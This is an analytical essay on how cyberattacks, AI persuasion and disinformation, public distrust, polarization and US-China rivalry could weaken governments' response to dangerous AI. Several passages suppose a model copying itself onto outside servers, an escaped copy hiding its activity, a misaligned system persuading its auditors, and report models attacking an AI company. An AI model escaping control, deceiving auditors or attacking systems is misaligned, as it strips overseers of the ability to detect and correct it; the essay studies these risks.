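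AI agents could eventually do much of this work, including installing updates and watching networks all night, for far less than a team of people would cost. The essay's author expects even small charities to be able to afford one. But somebody still has to buy the agent, give it access and take responsibility for its mistakes. The NSA's experience also suggests that even expert organisations can get an update wrong. In its assessment of AI threats up to 2027, the NCSC forecast that there would "almost certainly be a digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not.

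American local governments have also been losing help. CISA's workforce fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, after the Trump administration cut programmes and encouraged staff to leave. That autumn it stopped funding a service that shared warnings with state and local governments, and around 40% of positions in important areas were vacant, according to an internal memo. The agency planned to start hiring again in 2026. In October 2025 it could still order federal agencies to fix PHP within days, but it had fewer people to help counties that did not know where to start.

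The administration chose to make these cuts, partly because many Republicans objected to the agency's earlier work on election misinformation, and AI disruption did not cause them. The cuts removed nearly a third of the staff, a greater loss than any known AI-assisted attack has caused at a government agency. Rebuilding could take longer than restoring a network, because experienced people who left for better-paid jobs may not return.

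### When hardening outruns damage

Early discovery of flaws helps an organisation only if it installs fixes quickly enough. Suppose software makers release λ serious fixes a month for the programs a hospital uses. Attackers can exploit each flaw a months after its fix appears, and the hospital installs the fix after d months. If d is larger than a, the average number of flaws open to attack at any moment is

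λ × (d − a).

The figures below are invented.

| | Fixes a month (λ) | Attackers ready after (a) | Hospital installs after (d) | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 month | 3 months | 20 |
| AI finds many old flaws | 50 | Almost at once | 3 months | 150 |
| The same, with faster installation | 50 | Almost at once | 1 week | About 12 |
| Most old flaws fixed | 5 | Almost at once | 3 months | 15 |

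The slow hospital becomes much more exposed before it becomes slightly safer than it was at the start. A hospital that installs fixes within a week avoids most of this dangerous period. These calculations leave out flaws that attackers discover first, which programmes such as Glasswing should make rarer. They also depend on old flaws running out faster than programmers create new ones, which may not happen if AI produces a lot of hastily written code.

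Based on evidence from 2026, large technology companies and better-funded government agencies are probably close to the third row, while many hospitals and local governments are closer to the second. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. For at least the next few years, damage to poorly defended services will therefore probably grow faster than their defences improve.

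The networks that matter most for containing dangerous AI belong to AI companies, data centres, telecommunications firms and national security agencies. The largest models need specialised chips, so an escaped copy could not run on a town hall's server, although it might use that server to hide its activity or reach a better target. There are relatively few of these companies and agencies, and most can afford good engineers, so hardening their networks could improve the odds of containment even in years when hospitals suffer more attacks than ever.

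That advantage has limits, because a dangerous system might find flaws that every weaker model had missed, or persuade an employee to let it in. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with advice from the NCSC, and two models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Defenders would need to keep testing their networks against the strongest model available, before anyone else could use it to attack them.

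## Disinformation and the ability to know what is happening

A government whose computers all work can still be wrong about what is happening. It needs good information to notice a threat, and AI makes it easy to produce information that is slanted, false or too plentiful to read. Suppose again that a company's model has begun to copy itself onto outside servers. Officials might believe forged test results, dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, or take weeks to find an engineer's warning among thousands of machine-written messages.

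### Persuasion, deception and volume

Persuasion changes people's opinions, sometimes using only true statements. Deception gives them false beliefs about the facts. A large volume of messages can do harm without changing anyone's mind, because it uses up the time people need to sort good information from bad. A fact-checker can expose a forged document but can do little about a one-sided argument built from true statements, or about ten million letters, which are too many for anyone to read.

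Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. An analyst who monitors the foreign press could easily have mistaken several of these stories for independent reports of the same event.

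Fake comments can flood public consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million. Many of the fakes repeated the same few texts, which made them easier to spot, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used one to write 1,001 different comments on a healthcare proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and participants in a test could not tell them from real ones. Agencies should weigh arguments rather than count comments, so a flood of fakes need not change a decision, but it could make it easier to miss a comment from an engineer who knows that a proposed safety test does not work.

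### Kokotajlo's argument about persuasion tools

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI would make societies worse at reasoning before anyone built general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He expected this to happen through what he called persuasion tools, such as software that tests which messages work, feeds that select what people read, chatbots that argue for a chosen conclusion, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Persuasion does not require general intelligence, and language models were already improving quickly. A system that talks to millions of people can also learn what persuades them much faster than a twentieth-century propagandist could.

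Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use these tools on their own members as well as outsiders. Their followers would become harder to win back, and the world might end up with fewer and stronger ideologies. People would find it harder to notice and solve problems, including problems with AI.

He predicted a gradual, moderate decline rather than mass insanity, because he expected defences to improve too. He thought even a moderate decline mattered, because it would bring the critical threshold closer and leave less time to prevent an AI takeover.

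Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who argued for a gradual takeoff, replied that the problem was not really about AI. Some ideas always spread more easily than others, and any change in how people argue, including better education, alters which ones spread. He expected the ideas that spread after such a change to resemble ones that were already common. He also thought that persuasion mattered only relative to the other skills that shape the future, so it was unclear whether AI would make things worse. He granted that AI might change the balance suddenly, which was a reason for caution.

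Kokotajlo agreed that the contest was between ideologies, but doubted that it would settle so smoothly. Technology might change faster than ideas could adapt. Whoever controlled the platforms would have an advantage, and he saw no sign that recent improvements in education had made public debate much more rational. He also worried about false beliefs as well as bad values. Beliefs at least get some correction from reality, though many false ones spread anyway.

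### Experiments on persuasion

Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the persuasive effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of it remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by up to ten points, and roughly one respondent in ten switched sides. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

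Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which is some evidence against Kokotajlo's expectation that detailed data about people would be a great advantage. But special training made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so companies' safeguards on their own chatbots would not stop a determined propagandist.

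The most persuasive strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but this also made the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A campaign that only aims to persuade could therefore misinform people as a side effect.

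Some of the same researchers compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They paid the debaters to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Much of AI's advantage came from speed. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters did after coaching. People could hardly tell which claims were accurate.

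In a follow-up five to ten months later, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is unlikely to change many minds permanently, but a chatbot's influence might never wear off for people who talk to it every day.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and the models that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. An interest group could use AI to influence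 a consultation by collecting large numbers of real signatures, which checks for fakes would not catch.

### The liar's dividend

Good fakes also help people deny the truth, because a speaker can dismiss true evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes exist. The benefit the speaker gets from this is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, through five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation.

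In one experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. Denials also won over some supporters of the other party, and they worked better than an apology or silence. It is less clear whether people believed them. In one experiment, researchers asked directly whether the politician had made the offending remark, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35% after a denial. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found little or no change. A single denial did not reduce trust in the media. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain in support.

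Denials mostly failed against video when the researchers ran their experiments in 2021 and 2022, but convincing fake video was much rarer then. By September 2026, experts were worried that voters would start to doubt real footage, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Schiff and colleagues note that such doubt has already helped to provoke a failed coup in Gabon, after a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake.

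Evidence about a dangerous AI system would mostly be text, such as test reports, server logs and leaked memos, and false denials worked best against text. An AI company accused of hiding an AI system's escape could claim that a leaked memo was forged. Regulators would examine the memo more carefully than survey participants read a news story, but the company might only need to convince enough voters and legislators to delay an investigation.

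### Elections and the sceptics' case

Warnings about AI and elections have so far gone further than the evidence supports. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. Some fakes did circulate, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, but nobody has shown that they changed a national result.

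Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, have argued that this is unsurprising. The internet already offers more false content than people want, so making it easier to produce will not necessarily lead people to consume much more of it. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, and false stories mainly reach a small group of committed partisans. Higher quality adds little, because people who want to believe a story will accept a crude fake.

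Some experiments support the sceptics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger British experiments found an advantage for conversation, but their participants were paid volunteers. If 2% of voters had a conversation that moved their opinions by 12.9 points, average opinion in the country would move by about a quarter of a point, and that shift would shrink to less than a twentieth of a point some months later.

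The 2026 midterms brought far more AI content. Many AI-generated political advertisements did not disclose their use of AI, because only some states require disclosure (Franz and Ridout 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). By late October, the number of AI advertisements had passed 200, and their effect on the vote was still unknown (Dale Leal 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). Most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes (Walker 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). Forecasters had expected campaigns to spend more than $10 billion on advertising in this election cycle, so AI advertisements probably accounted for little more than 1% of it.

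Misinformation can harm election staff as well as votes. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, which works on election security, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it supported by AI. These threats can drive experienced staff out of public service even if hardly anyone believes the false story behind them.

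The sceptics' case is strong for mass opinion but weaker for small groups. It is hard to get millions of voters to spend ten minutes with a political chatbot, but easy to reach a few hundred officials who already use a chatbot to summarise reports and draft advice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. A company facing a new safety law could in principle use its model to influence the officials writing that law without their noticing.

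### AI as an aid to public reasoning

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had a chatbot respond to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. This effect was more durable than most effects of political persuasion, perhaps because the participants had never heard good answers to their arguments. But a chatbot can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on who instructs it.

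How well a chatbot corrects false beliefs also depends on whether people trust it. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of common misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. If each party comes to see the leading models as favoring the other, a correct answer about AI risk may convince only people who already agree with it.

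AI can check facts on a scale that people cannot match. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings of a sample correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Ministries could use similar tools to check incoming reports or to group millions of consultation responses by argument, which would undo much of the damage caused by the volume of material they receive.

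AI currently seems better at rebutting false claims than at detecting fake media. In Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

AI may also help people disagree more productively. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a heated political conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. Both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, without changing their own positions on the policy.

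### How specialists rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. False information ranked fifth for severity, with a mean score of 3.44 out of 5, just below the leading risks at 3.49. If nobody took new precautions, the experts thought it had a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

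That category covered AI systems that spread falsehoods by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate category, and 22% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns, behind only weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. Almost as many named the loss of a shared reality. The experts were much more pessimistic than the evidence from elections would suggest. They may be right that future systems will do more damage than past ones, but the figures reflect their opinions about harm in general. The experts were not asked whether false information would make governments less able to deal with other dangers from AI.

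### What it would take to mislead a government

Officials judging whether an AI system is dangerous would have better sources than social media. They could demand the company's records, question its engineers or test the model themselves. Disinformation is most likely to mislead them if they cannot do any of this and have to rely on evidence that anyone could have forged.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding an escaped model, and then they receive a recording of its engineers discussing the escape. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If they are 50 times as likely to receive such a recording when the company is hiding a model as when it isn't, the probability rises to 85%. If fakes become so common that such a recording is only three times as likely, the probability rises only to 25%, which may be too low to justify a raid. An inspector's finding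 that is ten times as likely if the company is hiding a model would then raise it to 77%. Widespread fakes therefore do the most harm to governments without inspectors of their own.

Governments have dismissed true warnings and believed false ones without AI. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion, partly because he suspected that Britain was trying to trick him into war. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion of Iraq partly by citing mobile weapons laboratories that an informant, codenamed Curveball, had made up. In both cases the leaders were already inclined towards the wrong conclusion, so it didn't take a flood of false reports to mislead them. A government that is counting on AI for economic growth or military advantage may be just as ready to believe a company's denial.

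Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might also mislead its auditors through persuasion. Expertise may offer only modest protection. In their experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Auditors who examine server logs and run their own tests would be less exposed than those who mainly question the model. But these checks require access and technical staff, and a country without them would have to trust the company or a foreign agency.

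## Distrust and polarization

A government can know exactly what an AI system has done and still fail to stop it. People may not believe the government's warning, or may ignore its instructions. Parties in a legislature or rival states may also all see the danger but be unable to agree on what to do. A more credible messenger helps when people doubt a warning, but not when two governments believe it and suspect each other of cheating.

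### Trust during the COVID-19 pandemic

The broadest evidence on trust in an emergency comes from COVID-19. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that no government could quickly change, such as seasons, altitude, population density and income. Then they looked for links between the adjusted rates and 28 other factors, including official preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption and several kinds of trust.

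Countries with more trust had fewer infections, but countries with high preparedness scores did not. The strongest link was with interpersonal trust, which researchers measure by asking people whether most others are trustworthy. If trust caused the difference, and every country had at least as much interpersonal trust as Denmark, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections (plausible range 24% to 51%). The same calculation for trust in government gives about 13% (6% to 18%). Trust in science had no significant link with infections. Neither trust in government nor interpersonal trust predicted what share of infected people died, so trust seems to have helped countries limit the spread of the virus rather than treat the sick.

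Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people take precautions more readily when they expect others to do the same. Both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, where vaccines were widely available. But vaccination cannot fully explain why trusting countries had fewer infections, because they already had fewer in the first ten months, before vaccines arrived. Smartphone data showed that people reduced their movements more in countries with little corruption, but showed no such link with trust, so it is still unclear what people in trusting countries did differently.

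None of this proves that trust prevented infections. The study compared whole countries, not individuals, and tested each factor separately. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and smaller income gaps, and those may be the real causes. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government had handled the pandemic. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using American survey answers from 2002 to 2018, and it still finds lower mortality where people trusted each other more, though this is also only a correlation.

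A government that people distrust may still get good information if they trust the staff who collect it. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, trust in health workers predicted how complete a country's COVID-19 data were, but trust in government did not. One possible reason is that people who trust health workers are more willing to take a test.

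A response to dangerous AI might need much less public cooperation than the response to the pandemic did, because halting a training run involves only a few companies, whereas slowing a virus requires hundreds of millions of people to change their behaviour. The pandemic is a better guide to an emergency in which a government asks people to disconnect their devices or go without AI services for several weeks.

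The 40% figure also describes a very large change in trust, and nobody has shown that AI disruption lowers trust by a similar amount. The experiments on job losses and cyberattacks found that both reduce confidence in democracy or government, but did not show how large the long-run effect is. They also did not measure trust between people, which was more strongly linked with infections than confidence in government was.

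### Whom Americans trust on AI

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust in politicians was also low. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey from the same month in which 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

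Americans trust independent experts to regulate AI more than they trust a new federal agency or AI companies. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, describes an October poll that asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency by a third, and AI companies by 21%. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

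Most of this distrust predates AI. In the mid-1960s about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. The share fell sharply during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and it has stayed below a third since 2007. Weaker AI could lower it further, but a government facing dangerous AI would have had little public trust anyway.

Many people distrust AI companies but still take the danger seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, at least 60% of respondents both distrusted them and supported the standards (74 + 86 − 100). But the poll cannot show that distrust increased support for the standards, because fear of AI might explain both.

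### Disputes over who is warning

In September 2026 the debate about AI risk shifted to the people warning of it. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Two days later President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change and the Russia investigation.

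David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming election. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that had drawn attention to the subject. When Amodei later proposed legislation, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to a December column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

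Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve its interests. For example, a safety audit that cost $50 million a year would hardly affect a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but it could bankrupt a start-up. An industry leader may welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more, which would answer Trump's question. Another possible answer is that the executives believe what they say. A company can profit from a true warning, so we can't tell from its motives alone whether the danger is real.

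Critics who share Sacks's suspicion draw different conclusions from it. Sacks wants worried companies to slow down voluntarily, and would rely on lawsuits over harmful products instead of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects that big business does not need to capture rules it created. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and argues that taking Amodei's warnings seriously means no longer trusting him with so much power.

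People who have spent years warning about AI have also turned against Anthropic. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that these people rarely agree about AI.

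The complaint about self-serving regulation is close to Sacks's, although many of the signatories think AI is far more dangerous than he does. Someone who hears both may reasonably conclude that Anthropic is untrustworthy, but would learn little about how dangerous AI is. Disputes like this could make warnings harder for the public to judge, even when no one has forged evidence.

### Does distrust weaken a warning?

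The polls suggest that people who distrust AI companies mostly also want outside control of them. Someone who thinks a company is reckless has a reason to want it inspected, whether or not they believe what its chief executive writes. The public may also not need to rely on companies' warnings, because it has seen AI cause trouble. For example, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Amodei's essay cited the attack. Distrust of companies may therefore do more good than harm when legislators have months to write a law.

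In an emergency, the same distrust could delay the government's response. Suppose again that a company finds its new model copying itself onto outside servers, but this time it calls the government immediately and asks officials to order every AI company to stop training until engineers understand what happened. Officials who suspect a publicity stunt or an attempt to slow down competitors may wait for proof. Only the company has the logs at that point, and its competitors have an incentive to encourage the suspicion.

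Distrust among officials matters more here than distrust among voters. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and starting to see them as a political liability. A president who had already called the danger a hoax would find it embarrassing to change his mind within hours. Independent experts, whom Americans say they trust most, could settle whether the danger was real, but only if they already had access to the company's systems.

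### An experiment on political messages about AI

Polarization would make it harder to act even on a warning that people believed. It can mean that opinions move towards the extremes, or that they line up with party loyalty. If a country were divided about AI but not along party lines, legislators would reach a deal more easily than if the split were partisan.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens to opinions when politicians start talking about AI. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most read a statement in which an invented politician predicted that automation and AI would be good for workers, bad for them, or some of each, while a control group read none. Everyone could then offer to sign one of three petitions, which called for promoting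 the technology, protecting workers from it, or both.

The gloomy statement increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the cheerful one reduced it by 2.6. But the gloomy statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, and the cheerful and balanced statements reduced it by 3 and 3.5 points, from about 45% in the control group. Among people who did choose a petition, those who had read the cheerful or balanced statement were four to six points more likely to choose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues therefore conclude that the statements reduced polarization as well as mobilization.

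This result has mixed implications for institutions' ability to respond to dangerous AI. People who move towards the middle may find it easier to agree, but people who lose interest put less pressure on their representatives. The result counts against both a simple version of the pessimistic argument, in which any political fight over AI drives the public apart, and the simple hope that voters will demand action once politicians talk about AI.

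The experiment measured division between supporters and opponents of the technology, not between parties. The politician had no party, and the statements were about jobs, not dangerous AI. A follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. Only about 3% of the original sample signed a petition on the website. The messages made some groups more polarized, including people who were neither working nor studying and people whose jobs AI was most likely to affect. Those groups would grow if AI displaced many workers, so the average result from 2024 may not hold during mass unemployment.

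Politicians were also saying little about AI at the time of the survey. Navigator Research found that by October 2026, 21% of Americans named AI among the five issues that most needed attention from the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025.

### The 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, passing 27 measures and defeating 13 proposals that would have helped developers. In Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the places that voted for restrictions. Many of these contests took place where residents were already angry enough to organise, so they were not a random sample of the country. Still, a campaign against the AI industry can evidently win support from both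 parties' voters.

AI mattered much less in people's choice of candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters in a post-election poll named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. This is compatible with the local results, since a voter can oppose a data centre and choose a senator because of grocery prices on the same ballot. In Navigator Research's poll, 61% of people put inflation among their top five issues, almost three times as many as chose AI. A politician who ignores the majority view on AI may therefore lose few votes.

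The local votes are also weak evidence about how institutions would respond to dangerous AI. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". Refusing a data centre does not ensure that anyone tests the models running in other data centres. Enough refusals could still give institutions more time to respond. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. In Texas, which accounts for 41% of it, the new governor had campaigned for a temporary halt to construction.

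Although voters mostly agreed, the parties had begun to divide. Democrats ran advertisements against Republicans who had voted in 2025 to block state AI laws, and defeated several of them in swing districts. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. But the Republican president opposes regulation and can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. This could produce deadlock even if most Republican voters want new rules.

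Those voters may also come to agree with their leaders. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell pollsters that global warming had already begun. Ten years later, after politicians had taken sides, the gap was more than 30 percentage points. Trump has now linked AI to global warming. Two weeks after his posts, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, a substantial gap, but still a majority of each party. If opinion on AI divides as slowly as opinion on the climate did, Congress has several years in which a bipartisan law would be popular.

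The two parties' voters agree most about general goals. Labow reports that similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. The disagreement about competition could matter a great deal, since the usual objection to slowing AI is that China would overtake the United States.

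### Rivalry between the United States and China

Relations between the United States and China were poor long before ChatGPT, but weaker AI has added new disputes. One is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

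A dispute like this can block an agreement that both sides would prefer. Suppose each state can hold back on dangerous AI or race to build it, and values the outcomes as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best, with a payoff of 4, if both hold back. A state that holds back alone gets 0, a state that races alone gets 3, and each gets 2 if both race. Each state therefore has to judge how likely the other is to keep its word. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at 60% would both race, even though each would prefer that both hold back.

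Accusations of cheating lower p. Inspections can raise it and also make a broken promise less harmful to the other side. If inspectors caught a violation early enough that holding back alone was worth 1 instead of 0, each state would need to be only 50% sure that the other would hold back. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other in 1987, but they signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors check. Distillation would be hard to police this way because the requests can look like those of ordinary customers. A very large training run is easier to find because it needs a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity.

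Distillation also complicates the claim that a pause would give China the lead. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If so, a pause by American companies would eventually slow Chinese companies too, because they would run out of stronger models to copy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation only one factor among several. If they are right, Chinese companies could keep improving their models without it, and the fear of losing the lead would be more reasonable.

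Inspections cannot help if a government does not believe in the danger. A government that thinks dangerous AI is a myth might value winning the race at 5 and mutual restraint at 4. Racing would then be its best choice even if it fully trusted its rival. Trump's comments in September came close to this position, and he said only China was happy about the campaign against AI. The next day, Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) described both China and Europe as worried about the technology. If the Chinese government is worried, persuading the White House that the danger exists may matter more for an agreement than reducing its distrust of China.

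## How earlier shocks have strengthened institutions

A crisis may leave a government with better laws, more staff and better-practised routines. This has happened with infectious disease, most clearly in Taiwan and South Korea. Other governments went through outbreaks in the same years and learned little, or drew conclusions that left them worse prepared.

### How a crisis opens the way to reform

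In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments neglect some problems for decades and then act on them within months. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that officials might take up; solutions, which specialists often work out long before anyone asks for them; and politics, meaning who holds office and what voters seem to want. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, and supporters of a reform can pass it if they act quickly. A disaster can bring the streams together, and Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event.

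In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) prefer Thomas Birkland's narrower definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, it affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will change anything.

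In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along a long stretch of the Alaskan coast. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, so it had many proposals to choose from, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to the intangible damage and an already highly polarized debate. A near miss with an AI model would probably be more like Three Mile Island, because there would be no visible damage.

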